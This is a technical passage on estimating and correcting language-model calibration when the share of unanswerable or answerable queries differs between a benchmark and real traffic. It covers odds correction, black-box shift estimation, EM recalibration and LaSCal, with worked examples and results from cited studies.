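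Benchmarks often define unanswerable questions more broadly. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), AbstentionBench tests whether models decline to answer when they should and covers six reasons for declining: missing context, unclear intent, a false premise, a fact unknown to anyone, a subjective question, and an answer that has changed since training. Subjective questions do not belong in a calibration target. In one evaluation, 44.7% of the 8,220 prompts were unanswerable, a share that reflects the benchmark's design.

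Multiple-choice questions need separate treatment because a model can guess the right option. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that models usually reported 25% confidence on unknowable questions, such as the one about the Madrid kiosk, but were right far more often than that. The calculations below are for open questions, where any substantive answer to an unanswerable question is wrong.

### Scoring an abstention

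An abstention is a response that declines to give a substantive answer. Because it has no answer to grade as correct or incorrect, the simplest rule is to leave abstentions out of the calibration curve and report their rate separately.

Questions with false premises are harder to classify as answerable or unanswerable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the question "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" in its grading instructions. Under these instructions, a model abstains correctly if it refuses to answer or points out the mistake, even if it then answers a corrected version of the question. A developer can use a different rule, but has to apply the same one to the benchmark and the target queries.

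Some published accuracy figures count abstentions as successes. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, report two measures:

abstention accuracy = (right answers + appropriate abstentions) / all responses

reliable accuracy = right answers / substantive answers

When the share of unanswerable questions rises, a model that recognizes most of them can score higher on abstention accuracy even as its reliable accuracy falls. The correction for a changed base rate has to use reliable accuracy, because both it and the calibration curve cover only substantive answers.

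### A worked case

Suppose a model gives a substantive answer to every question. It assigns a confidence of 0.85 to its answers to half of the answerable questions, and 90% of those answers are right. It assigns the same confidence to its answers to a quarter of the unanswerable questions, and all of those answers are wrong. The table compares 1,000 benchmark questions, 90% of them answerable, with 1,000 target queries, 60% of them answerable.

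| Answers at 0.85 | Benchmark | Target |
|---|---|---|
| To answerable questions | 450 | 300 |
| To unanswerable questions | 25 | 100 |
| Right | 405 | 270 |
| Accuracy | 405 / 475 = 85.3% | 270 / 400 = 67.5% |

At a confidence of 0.85, the model is almost perfectly calibrated on the benchmark but overconfident by 17.5 points on the target questions, even though its behavior on each kind of question is the same in both.

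The rest of the curve can move just as far. Suppose the model gives all its other answers a confidence of 0.6, and 70% of those answers are right when the question is answerable. On the benchmark, 315 of the 525 answers at 0.6 are right, or 60%. In the target, 210 of 600 are right, or 35%. ECE rises from 0.1 to 22 percentage points, while AUROC stays at 0.66.

### Deriving the odds correction

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer given with confidence s is correct are

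odds at s = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)]

The first bracket is the overall odds of a correct answer. The second compares how often correct and wrong answers get confidence s, and label shift means that this comparison is the same in both populations. Dividing the target's equation by the benchmark's therefore removes the second bracket:

target odds at s = benchmark odds at s × (target overall odds / benchmark overall odds)

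The developer turns the result back into an accuracy by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

In the worked case, the model answers 80% of answerable questions correctly, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 80% = 72% on the benchmark and 0.6 × 80% = 48% in the target. The overall odds of a correct answer are 72/28 = 2.57 on the benchmark and 48/52 = 0.92 in the target, so the ratio of target to benchmark odds is 0.359. Multiplying the benchmark odds at a given confidence by this ratio gives the true target accuracy at both 0.85 and 0.6. At 0.85, the odds fall from 405/70 = 5.79 to 2.08, which is an accuracy of 2.08 / 3.08 = 67.5%. At 0.6, they fall from 1.5 to 0.54, which is an accuracy of 35%.

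The benchmark does not have to contain any unanswerable questions. If it had only answerable ones, accuracy would be 90% at a confidence of 0.85 and 80% overall. The odds of a correct answer at 0.85 would then be 9, and the ratio of the overall odds in use to those on the benchmark would be 0.92 / 4 = 0.231. Multiplying the two would again give an estimate of 67.5%. Category weights cannot produce this estimate, because they require the benchmark to include questions from every category that appears in use.

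Every term in the formula has to exclude abstentions. Suppose the model declines half of the unanswerable questions, regardless of the confidence it would have given them. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is then 75.8% on the benchmark and 60% in the target, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 77.1% at a confidence of 0.85. Using the old figures of 72% and 48%, which count abstentions as wrong, would give 71.7%.

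### Starting from accuracy, not from confidence

The formula starts from the accuracy measured at a given confidence, and putting the model's stated confidence in its place is safe only if the model was calibrated on the benchmark. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, write the same correction as a function of z, the benchmark accuracy at a given output:

g(z) = w(1) × z / [w(1) × z + w(0) × (1 − z)]

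Here w(1) is the target share of correct answers divided by the benchmark share, and w(0) is the same ratio for wrong answers. In the worked case, w(1) is 48/72 and w(0) is 52/28.

One simulation used a miscalibrated classifier and was built so that label shift held. The share of positive cases fell from 50% in the source to 10% in the target, and 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels were available.

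| Method | Typical calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on the source only | 13 points | 0.029 |
| Correct the odds only | 16 points | 0.035 |
| Recalibrate on the target only | 4 points | 0.060 |
| Recalibrate on the source, then correct the odds | 1 point | 0.013 |

The middle column shows root mean square errors. Correcting the odds without recalibrating first was worse than ignoring the shift. Recalibrating on only 100 target labels gave fairly good calibration, but it merged answers into so few groups that it had the worst Brier score of the four. The combined method used the target labels only to estimate the base rate, which takes far fewer labels than estimating a whole curve.

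Results on real text also support calibrating first. In the classification tasks of *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), most of the improvement under shifted class shares came from calibrating on labelled development data. The method also estimated the class shares without target labels. Correcting for them lowered ECE by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two data sets where the tested system, Jev, had been worst calibrated.

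### Why the worked case comes out exactly right

All the correct answers are to answerable questions, so changing the share of unanswerable questions does not affect the distribution of confidence among correct answers. Wrong answers are given to both kinds of question, and their mix changes. Answerable questions account for 180 of the 280 wrong answers on the benchmark but only 120 of the 520 in the target.

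This makes no difference to the correction in the worked case because the model gives a confidence of 0.85 equally often in the two groups. Of every 100 answerable questions, it answers 20 wrongly, 5 of them with a confidence of 0.85. That is 25% of the wrong answers, the same as the share of unanswerable questions that get 0.85. When the two percentages differ, the label shift assumption fails and so does the formula. The next table varies the share of unanswerable questions that get 0.85 and keeps everything else the same.

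| Unanswerable questions at 0.85 | Benchmark accuracy at 0.85 | Formula's estimate | True target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 76.4% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 72.6% | 79.4% |
| 25% | 85.3% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 63.1% | 58.7% |
| 50% | 81.0% | 60.5% | 54.0% |

The estimate is too high when the model is more confident on unanswerable questions than on its ordinary mistakes, and too low when it is less confident. The formula still removes most of the error in the lower rows, but it introduces an error in the top row. There, the model never gives an unanswerable question a confidence of 0.85, so its accuracy at that confidence stays the same however many such questions it receives.

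If the benchmark marks which questions are unanswerable, the developer can avoid the assumption by stratifying by answerability, weighting answerable questions by 0.6 / 0.9 and unanswerable ones by 0.4 / 0.1. This gives the true accuracy in every row if the model gives unanswerable questions in use the same confidence as those on the benchmark.

### How much confidence unanswerable questions attract

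In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) compared the two groups of wrong answers directly. He tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Four models received 150 questions of each kind, and the fifth received 120 of each. The models answered between 28% and 42% of the answerable questions correctly. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, in standardized units.

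For Gemma 2 2B, mean confidence was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers to answerable questions, and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. In all five models, the gap between the two groups of wrong answers was at most 35% of the gap between correct and wrong answers to answerable questions. Three models were slightly more confident on unanswerable questions than when they got answerable ones wrong, and two were slightly less confident. Only one of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero, and Wagner warns that the other four results do not prove that the groups are equal.

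This is encouraging for the odds correction, but the formula requires more than equal means. A model can have the same average confidence on two groups of questions and still give 0.85 at different rates in each. SelfAware also takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. A simple classifier given only the words of a question predicted answerability with an AUROC of 0.87, so the two groups differ in topic as well as answerability.

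CREPE controls for topic much better. Its questions all come from one Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Wagner used 500 with a false premise and 500 without. Raw confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.58, so the models were about as confident on false premises as on ordinary questions. He did not grade the long answers for correctness, so the label-shift condition remains untested on CREPE. But if unanswerable questions received a confidence of 0.85 as often as answerable ones do in the worked case, the bottom row of the table would apply, and the formula would overestimate accuracy by 6.5 points.

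Invented entities had the opposite effect in a smaller test. Gemma 2 2B was much less confident about non-existent countries than about prominent real ones, with an AUROC of 0.90. Part of that difference may be because the questions about real countries were easy. Still, a benchmark whose unanswerable questions are all about invented names could make a model look safer than it is when users ask questions based on false premises they believe.

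The way a developer asks for confidence also matters. When Wagner asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, their replies separated answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but at most 0.66 for the Qwen models he reports. On CREPE, none of the five models exceeded 0.66. The condition therefore has to hold for the specific confidence measure the product uses and the unanswerable questions its users ask.

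### Removing the right answer from the same question

The cleanest way to isolate a change in answerability is to keep the question and remove the right answer from its options. Wilcox and colleagues did this with 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. In one version, the options were the right answer, three wrong answers and an option to abstain. The other version replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. Half the items were therefore answerable, and both halves had the same topics and wording. Language models wrote and checked the questions, so some errors may remain.

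Eight current models answered each version three times, giving 9,312 responses. When the right answer was present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases were 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, and only these two were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

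Wilcox and colleagues found that most of these models choose an option almost as often when none is valid as when one is, so accuracy falls as the share of answerable questions falls. They did not record confidence, so their results cannot show how a calibration curve moves.

The share of a model's abstentions that are appropriate also depends on how many questions are answerable. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of items with a valid option and 74.1% of items without one. The benchmark has equal numbers of each, so 74.1 / (63.0 + 74.1) = 54% of the model's abstentions were appropriate. If only 10% of items had no valid option and the model abstained at the same rates, 12% of its abstentions would be appropriate.

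### Confidence on ALCUNA

*Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports confidence for both answerable and unanswerable questions from ALCUNA. It used 88 answerable questions and 158 unanswerable ones about fabricated entities, so 36% were answerable. The paper asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 and counted any response at 5 or below as an abstention.

| Version of the model | Accuracy, answerable | ECE, answerable | Unanswerable questions above 5 |
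|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 0.014 | 75% |
| C3RL | 97.7% | 0.002 | 27% |
| SaySelf | 96.6% | 0.242 | 4% |

C3RL, their training method, rewards both correct answers and suitable confidence. SaySelf rewards only suitable confidence.

The original model looks very well calibrated on answerable questions, but it gave a confidence above 5 on three quarters of the unanswerable ones. Nearly all its answers to the answerable questions must also have been above 5, because its accuracy on them was high and its ECE was low. As a result, only about 40% of all its answers above 5 were right. If the model behaved the same way but 90% of the questions were answerable, about 90% of its answers above 5 would be right. C3RL raises this share to about two thirds on the original mix of questions and about 95% on the mix with 90% answerable questions. SaySelf almost eliminates confident answers to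 unanswerable questions, but it makes the model badly underconfident on the answerable ones.

These results show how much the mix matters, but they cannot be used to test the odds correction. The original model made only about two mistakes on the 88 answerable questions, too few to estimate how confident it is when it makes ordinary mistakes. Unlike in the Arctic study, the answerable and unanswerable questions are not matched pairs. The prompt also included an instruction, absent from many products, to report a confidence of 1 if the model needed more information.

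### A changed base rate with the topic held fixed

A change in accuracy need not be label shift, even when topics and question templates stay the same. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 answerable questions from shared templates in six subject areas. Each question had one, two, four or six correct answers, with 3,000 questions for each number. For example, when a question asked for a winner of a given award, the number of correct answers depended on the range of years it allowed.

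Llama 3.1 70B was right on 48.0% of questions with one correct answer and 61.7% of those with six. Its confidence, measured by agreement between repeated answers, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The model went from 3 points overconfident to 26 points underconfident because its correct answers no longer agreed with one another. Under label shift, average confidence would have risen with accuracy, as long as correct answers had higher confidence than wrong ones. The model's stated confidence also fell, but only from 94.8% to 92.3%.

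*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) applied the odds correction to a different kind of shift. It tested predictors that forecast how an AI agent's run will end from the early part of the run. The benchmark stayed the same, but the runs came from language models absent from the predictors' training data. Correcting with each new model's true outcome rate reduced the pooled calibration gap from 0.106 to 0.042 for forecasts of failure, but only from 0.019 to 0.017 for forecasts of success. Gaps of at least 0.10 remained in three cases, including one of 0.142 for GPT-5 mini, so knowing the exact base rate did not make up for differences in how the individual models behaved.

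The formula needs some correct and some wrong answers in both populations. One model succeeded on every test run, which made its odds of success infinite and the corrected values useless, so the audit excluded it.

### When the topic changes too

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, give enough detail to check label shift across very different benchmarks. They trained models on mathematics problems with numerical answers to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and evaluated the confidence stated after reasoning. The test sets were BigMathDigits (more problems of the same kind), TriviaQA (general trivia), GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science) and SimpleQA. Every question in these sets has a reference answer, so the share of correct answers changes between sets but the share of answerable questions does not. The topic also changes, and GPQA has a different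 format.

These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test set | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 1,000 | 78% | 0.028 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 63% | 0.082 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| GPQA | 198 | 38% | 0.093 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 5% | 0.296 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The model answered each question three times, or twelve times for GPQA. Finlay and colleagues used BigMathDigits to choose which version of the model to report, so its reported ECE on that dataset is probably slightly too low.

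Label shift would keep the last two columns constant. They are nearly constant from mathematics to trivia, but on GPQA and SimpleQA the model was much less confident in both its right and wrong answers. If the mathematics confidences held on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 0.63, average confidence would be 0.63 × 0.835 + 0.37 × 0.545 = 0.73, or 10 points above accuracy. The actual gap was 8 points. The same calculation predicts overconfidence of 27 points on GPQA and 51 on SimpleQA, but the actual figures were 5 and 30.

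For the 30-billion-parameter model, the label-shift assumption predicts overconfidence of 20 points on TriviaQA, 19 on GPQA and 61 on SimpleQA, but the actual figures were 11, 1 and 40. The assumption does not hold for this model even on trivia, so the close match for the smaller model may be luck.

In all six comparisons, the model was less overconfident than label shift predicts, because it lowered its confidence on harder material. An odds correction based on the mathematics benchmark would not account for that adjustment. If the target questions differ from the benchmark in topic as well as base rate, a developer should therefore correct the odds separately within each topic, starting from benchmark questions on that topic.

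## Estimating the new base rate from traffic without labels

The odds correction requires the model's overall accuracy on the target queries, which logs do not record. Under label shift, a developer can infer it from the confidence scores alone, because confidence is distributed the same way in the logs as on the benchmark among correct answers, and likewise among wrong answers. If high-confidence answers are rarer in the logs than on the benchmark, the share of correct answers must be lower too.

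### Inverting the confidence rates

Let a be the share of correct benchmark answers that have high confidence, b the same share for wrong benchmark answers, and h the share of all logged answers that have high confidence. If accuracy in the target is π, then

h = π × a + (1 − π) × b

and solving for π gives

π = (h − b) / (a − b)

In the earlier worked case, 90% of the benchmark questions but only 60% of the target queries were answerable. On the benchmark, the model gave a confidence of 0.85 to 405 of its 720 correct answers (56.25%) and to 70 of its 280 wrong ones (25%). In the logs, 40% of all answers have that confidence. The estimated target accuracy is therefore (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.5625 − 0.25) = 48%, which matches the true value.

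Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call the general method black-box shift estimation. Their motivating example is a system that finds pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays in August and in 5% the following January. The method handles any number of classes by writing one equation for each possible output. With correct and wrong answers as the classes, and high and low confidence as the outputs, the equations are

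0.405 × w(correct) + 0.070 × w(wrong) = 0.40

0.315 × w(correct) + 0.210 × w(wrong) = 0.60

The four numbers on the left are shares of all benchmark answers and form the confusion matrix. Each w is a class's target share divided by its benchmark share. Solving the equations, which amounts to inverting the matrix, gives w(correct) = 0.667 and w(wrong) = 1.857. Multiplying 0.667 by the benchmark accuracy of 72% again gives a target accuracy of 48%.

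The method requires label shift, an invertible matrix, and a benchmark with examples of every class. It works even if the model's confidence is uncalibrated, because it uses a confidence value such as 0.85 only to identify a group of answers.

### When unanswerable questions draw more confidence

In the worked case, the model gives 0.85 to a quarter of the unanswerable questions, as label shift requires. The next table changes only that rate. True accuracy in the target is 48% in every row.

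| Unanswerable questions at 0.85 | Wrong benchmark answers at 0.85 | All logged answers at 0.85 | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.1% | 30% | 35% |
| 10% | 19.6% | 34% | 39% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 40% | 48% |
| 40% | 30.4% | 46% | 60% |
| 50% | 33.9% | 50% | 72% |

If 40% of unanswerable questions get high confidence, the method gives an accuracy estimate of 60%, which is 12 points too high. This happens because the developer mistakes confident answers to unanswerable questions in the logs for correct answers.

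In the last row, the model is as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The confidence scores in the logs therefore have the same distribution as those on the benchmark, and the method estimates accuracy at 72%, the benchmark's figure. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the class shares have changed if and only if the distribution of outputs has. Those assumptions fail here, since accuracy falls by 24 points while the distribution of outputs stays the same. The case is realistic, because the models Wagner tested were about as confident on questions with false premises as on ordinary ones.

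If the benchmark marks unanswerable questions, a developer can use answerability as the class instead of correctness. In the 40% row, the model gives 0.85 on half of the answerable questions, so the answerable share of the logs is (0.46 − 0.40) / (0.50 − 0.40) = 60%. The model is right on 80% of answerable questions, and 0.6 × 80% gives the true accuracy of 48%. But the denominator is much smaller than when the class is correctness, so the estimate is less precise. With only 100 unanswerable questions on the benchmark and 10,000 logged queries, the estimated 60% would have a standard error of about 23 points. In the last row, the denominator is zero, so the method can't produce an estimate.

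When the topic changes, the method can also underestimate accuracy. The same inversion works with mean confidence in place of the share of high-confidence answers, so the results of Finlay and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model allow a rough test, with mathematics as the benchmark. On trivia, the inversion implies an accuracy of roughly 55%, but the true value is 63%. On GPQA and SimpleQA, the model's mean confidence across all answers was lower than its mean confidence on wrong mathematics answers, so the implied accuracy is negative. Implementations usually set negative weights to zero, which would hide this warning sign and give an accuracy of 0%.

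### When correct and wrong answers have similar confidence

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the target shares have a unique solution when the classes' output distributions are linearly independent, which means that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. With two classes, correct and wrong answers, this condition holds if their confidence distributions differ. A model that guesses at random and always reports 25% fails the condition, because any target accuracy would produce the same logs.

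In theory, any difference between a and b is enough, but a small one makes the estimate unreliable in practice because every error in h is multiplied by 1 / (a − b). This factor is 3.2 in the worked case. If 45% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones had high confidence, it would be 20, and a one-point error in h would become a 20-point error in the estimated accuracy.

The benchmark rates a and b have sampling errors too. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is approximately

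[var(h) + π² × var(a) + (1 − π)² × var(b)] / (a − b)²

With 10,000 logged answers and the 1,000 benchmark answers from the worked case, the estimated base rate has a standard error of 5.4 points. Unlimited logs would reduce it only to 5.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 280 wrong answers on the benchmark. Grading about 86 randomly chosen target answers would give the same 5.4-point standard error without assuming label shift. If the rates were 45% and 40%, the standard error of the estimate from logs would be 37 points.

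Lipton and colleagues derive a general bound with the same behaviour. The squared error of the weights is at most a constant times

(1 / σ²) × [(sum of w(k)²) × log n / n + K × log m / m]

where n is the number of benchmark items, m the number of unlabelled target items and K the number of classes. σ measures how well the outputs separate the classes, and it is zero when they can't separate some of them at all. The bound also grows with the weights, so a large shift is harder to estimate than a small one.

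Estimating b is also harder when the model is very accurate. If a model gets 98% of 1,000 benchmark questions right, the developer has only 20 wrong answers to use. Harder benchmark questions would produce more mistakes, but the model may be less confident in those mistakes than in the ones it makes for users.

*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) addresses this noise by replacing the single estimate with a probability distribution over possible target shares. The method also treats the confusion matrix as uncertain and lets similar classes, such as cars and buses, share information. This sharing helps little when the only classes are correct and wrong, but a developer could still use the interval around the estimate. The interval accounts for sampling noise but assumes label shift. If the model answers unanswerable questions with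 extra confidence, that assumption fails, and more data will narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

### Expectation-maximization

Sorting answers into high and low confidence discards the difference between 0.81 and 0.99. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a procedure in 2002 that uses each answer's exact score. It is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden labels and updating the quantities that depend on them. Let p be accuracy on the benchmark and c(i) the calibrated confidence of logged answer i.

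1. Set the target accuracy π to p.
2. Correct each answer's probability for the current value of π:

   r(i) = (π / p) × c(i) / [(π / p) × c(i) + ((1 − π) / (1 − p)) × (1 − c(i))]

3. Set π to the average of r(i) over all logged answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π stops changing.

Step 2 is the odds correction in another form. In the worked case, the calibrated values are the benchmark accuracies, 85.3% at the higher confidence and 60% at the lower. In the first round, π equals p, so the probabilities don't change, and their average over the logs is 0.4 × 85.3% + 0.6 × 60% = 70.1%. The next round lowers each probability to match an accuracy of 70.1%, and the average drops to 68.3%. The estimate is 57% after ten rounds and 51% after 20, and it settles at 48%.

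A developer who stops EM too early will therefore overestimate accuracy. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave, so EM can't settle on a maximum that is only local. Its estimates also stay between 0% and 100%, unlike those from the inversion. But EM depends on label shift just as much as the inversion does, and with the inputs from the 40% row of the table it also arrives at 60%.

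### Why EM needs calibrated confidence

Black-box shift estimation counts how often each output occurs, while EM assumes the stated probabilities are accurate. If the model in the worked case stated 0.95 and 0.70 instead of 0.85 and 0.60, with the same accuracy as before, the inversion would still give 48%, but EM with p = 72% would rise to 100%. Mean confidence in the logs would be 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 80%, and EM would treat the excess over 72% as evidence that accuracy had risen.

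Alexandari and colleagues recommend setting p to the model's average confidence on the benchmark instead of its measured accuracy. They prove that, with enough data and no shift, EM returns its starting value only if p is set this way. In the example, average benchmark confidence is 81.9%, and EM now estimates 64%. That is better than 100% but still 16 points too high, so the scores themselves need recalibration.

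Temperature scaling is often not enough, because it has no term for a general tendency towards one class. Alexandari and colleagues add such a term for each class and call the result bias-corrected temperature scaling. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling. In terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds,

calibrated log-odds = s × original log-odds + t

where the developer fits s and t to labelled benchmark answers. In the example, s = 0.64 and t = −0.14 turn 0.95 into 0.853 and 0.70 into 0.60, and EM then gives 48%.

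Alexandari and colleagues tested the combination on images, changing the class shares at random. The table shows the median squared error of the estimated weights on CIFAR-10 under a strong shift, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images.

| Method | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.00795 | 0.00693 | 0.00022 |
| Black-box shift estimation, using probabilities | 0.00092 | 0.00091 | 0.00104 |

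Without recalibration, EM's error was almost nine times that of black-box shift estimation, but with bias correction it was about a fifth of black-box shift estimation's error. However, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a regularized version of black-box shift estimation had lower error than EM under a mild shift with 10,000 images (0.073 against 0.088).

Garg and colleagues explain both halves of this result. They show that EM approaches the true weights as the data grow if its inputs are calibrated and the classes are distinguishable. In an example with two equally common classes and one cut-off, the error is proportional to the miscalibration and to the size of the shift, so a miscalibrated model can seem fine in a test without shift. They also show that black-box shift estimation is roughly EM with a very coarse recalibration that uses only the confusion matrix. The lost detail accounts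 for its larger errors. In their experiments, EM's mean squared error was two to ten times lower.

With more than two classes, EM requires the predicted probabilities to be jointly calibrated. Here the only classes are correct and wrong, and the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so ordinary calibration on the benchmark is enough.

Calibration also limits how well the new base rate can be estimated from a continuous stream of traffic. In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) study a classifier that keeps updating its estimate as unlabelled data arrive. They divide its error into a part that disappears over time and a part that depends on the quality of the calibration. Finer calibration preserves more information but leaves fewer labelled examples for each level, so they propose a way to balance the two.

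*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes LEIP, an alternative to EM. LEIP first counts the predicted classes of the items the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each prediction for the current counts and adding it to them. On CIFAR-10 under a strong shift, with bias-corrected scores and 2,500 labelled images, LEIP had a mean squared error of 0.0021, compared with 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for the regularized matrix method. Without recalibration, the matrix method had the lowest error.

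LEIP is a poor fit for estimating a language model's accuracy, though. It assumes that the most confident predictions are nearly all correct and records only the more likely class for each item. In the worked case, every answer is more likely to be correct than wrong on the benchmark, so LEIP would count the first group as entirely correct and estimate an accuracy of 100%.

### Calibration error without target labels

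With an estimate of π, the developer can return to the calibration curve. Popordanoska and colleagues derive an estimator of calibration error that needs labels only from the source. For confidence bin b, accuracy in the target is

acc(b) = P(correct and in b) / P(in b)

= P(in b | correct) × π / P(in b)

where every probability refers to the target. Under label shift, P(in b | correct) is the same on the benchmark, so

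acc(b) = w × (benchmark share of answers that are correct and in b) / (log share of answers in b)

where w is π divided by benchmark accuracy. In the worked case, w is 0.667. Accuracy is 0.667 × 0.405 / 0.40 = 67.5% at a confidence of 0.85 and 0.667 × 0.315 / 0.60 = 35% at 0.6. ECE is then 0.40 × 17.5 + 0.60 × 25 = 22 points, the same as the true value found earlier with labels.

An error in the estimated base rate π carries over directly to the estimated ECE. When the model assigns a confidence of 0.85 to 40% of unanswerable questions, the estimated ECE is 11 points and the true ECE is 23.5. When it assigns that confidence to 50% of them, the estimate is 3.5 points and the true ECE is 24.5.

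If label shift holds, estimated weights can work almost as well as true ones. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) simulates two classes that are equally common in the source, but one makes up 80% of the target. Recalibrating the bins with estimated weights gave nearly the same curve as with true weights, and both curves were close to the diagonal.

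Popordanoska and colleagues tested their estimator on images and on Amazon reviews, where the models predicted a rating from one to five stars. They measured calibration separately for each class, squared the gaps and averaged them over the classes, so their figures can't be compared with the ECEs above. The table gives calibration error multiplied by 100. iWildCam consists of camera-trap photographs of animals.

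| Data and model | Source | Target, with labels | Target, estimated without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Amazon, DistilRoBERTa | 1.71 | 3.50 | 3.36 |
| Amazon, BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Amazon, DistilBERT | 2.37 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| iWildCam, ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| iWildCam, ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| iWildCam, ViT-Large, higher resolution | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
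| iWildCam, Swin-Large | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

In all eight cases, the estimate was closer than the source figure to the true target error. It was too low for three of the four text models, by as much as 15%, and too high for all four wildlife models, by as much as 28%. On CIFAR-10, the estimate also tracked a decrease in error. For one network, the error fell from 0.88 on balanced data to 0.54 when the most common class in the target was twice as frequent as the rarest, and the estimate was 0.54.

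These tests are easier for the method than a language model's traffic would be. The researchers created each shift by sampling some classes more often than others, which guarantees that the label shift assumption holds. The classes were star ratings and species, and the examples within each class stay the same when the class becomes more or less frequent. A language model's wrong answers include different kinds of failure, and the proportions of each kind can change.

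### LaSCal

In *LaSCal* (2024), Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues then use the estimator to recalibrate. They choose the temperature that minimizes the estimated calibration error in the target, so temperature scaling needs no labels from the target. The figures below are summed, not averaged, over classes and then averaged over four models.

| Data | No recalibration | Temperature scaling on the source | EM with bias correction | LaSCal |
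|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam | 19.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |

LaSCal lowered DistilRoBERTa's ordinary ECE, which considers only the class the model chose, from 19.1 to 2.8 points on Amazon reviews. Temperature scaling on source data and EM with bias correction each lowered it to about 3.5 points.

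On CIFAR-100, LaSCal chose a much higher temperature than other methods did, and Popordanoska and colleagues suspect the optimization process is the cause. A very high temperature makes all 100 classes look almost equally likely. Since the target had equal numbers of each class, a model that gave every class 1% would have perfect class-wise calibration but be useless as a classifier. Temperature scaling does not change which class ranks first, so it does not affect accuracy. However, a low calibration error alone does not show that the confidences are still useful, whereas the Brier score would reveal a loss of usefulness.

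LaSCal also did better than temperature scaling fitted on the source data for reviews by new users and photographs from new locations, where the inputs changed along with the class shares. These results are encouraging for moderate departures from label shift, but neither test changed what the classes meant.

The estimator needs a lot of data. In tests on tissue images with and without tumours, it overstated calibration error with samples of 1,000 and needed about 4,000 to be accurate. Its estimates also varied more when the shift was larger. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classes with fewer than 20 source examples gave unreliable weights. For a language model, wrong answers are usually the scarce class, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions may be too small even when the label shift assumption holds.

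## Checking whether the corrected estimate can be trusted

A corrected calibration figure can be badly wrong even when the calculation is right, because the target queries have no labels to check it against. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can remove this risk without target labels or a further assumption.

Their proof compares two possible targets. In both, every query looks the same and the model gives every answer the same confidence. In one target 1/4 of the answers are correct, and in the other 3/4 are. The labelled benchmark and the unlabelled logs are identical in the two cases, so any method must return the same corrected confidence q in both. The calibration error is |q − 1/4| in the first target and |q − 3/4| in the second. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. The best compromise, q = 1/2, has an error of 1/4 in both targets.

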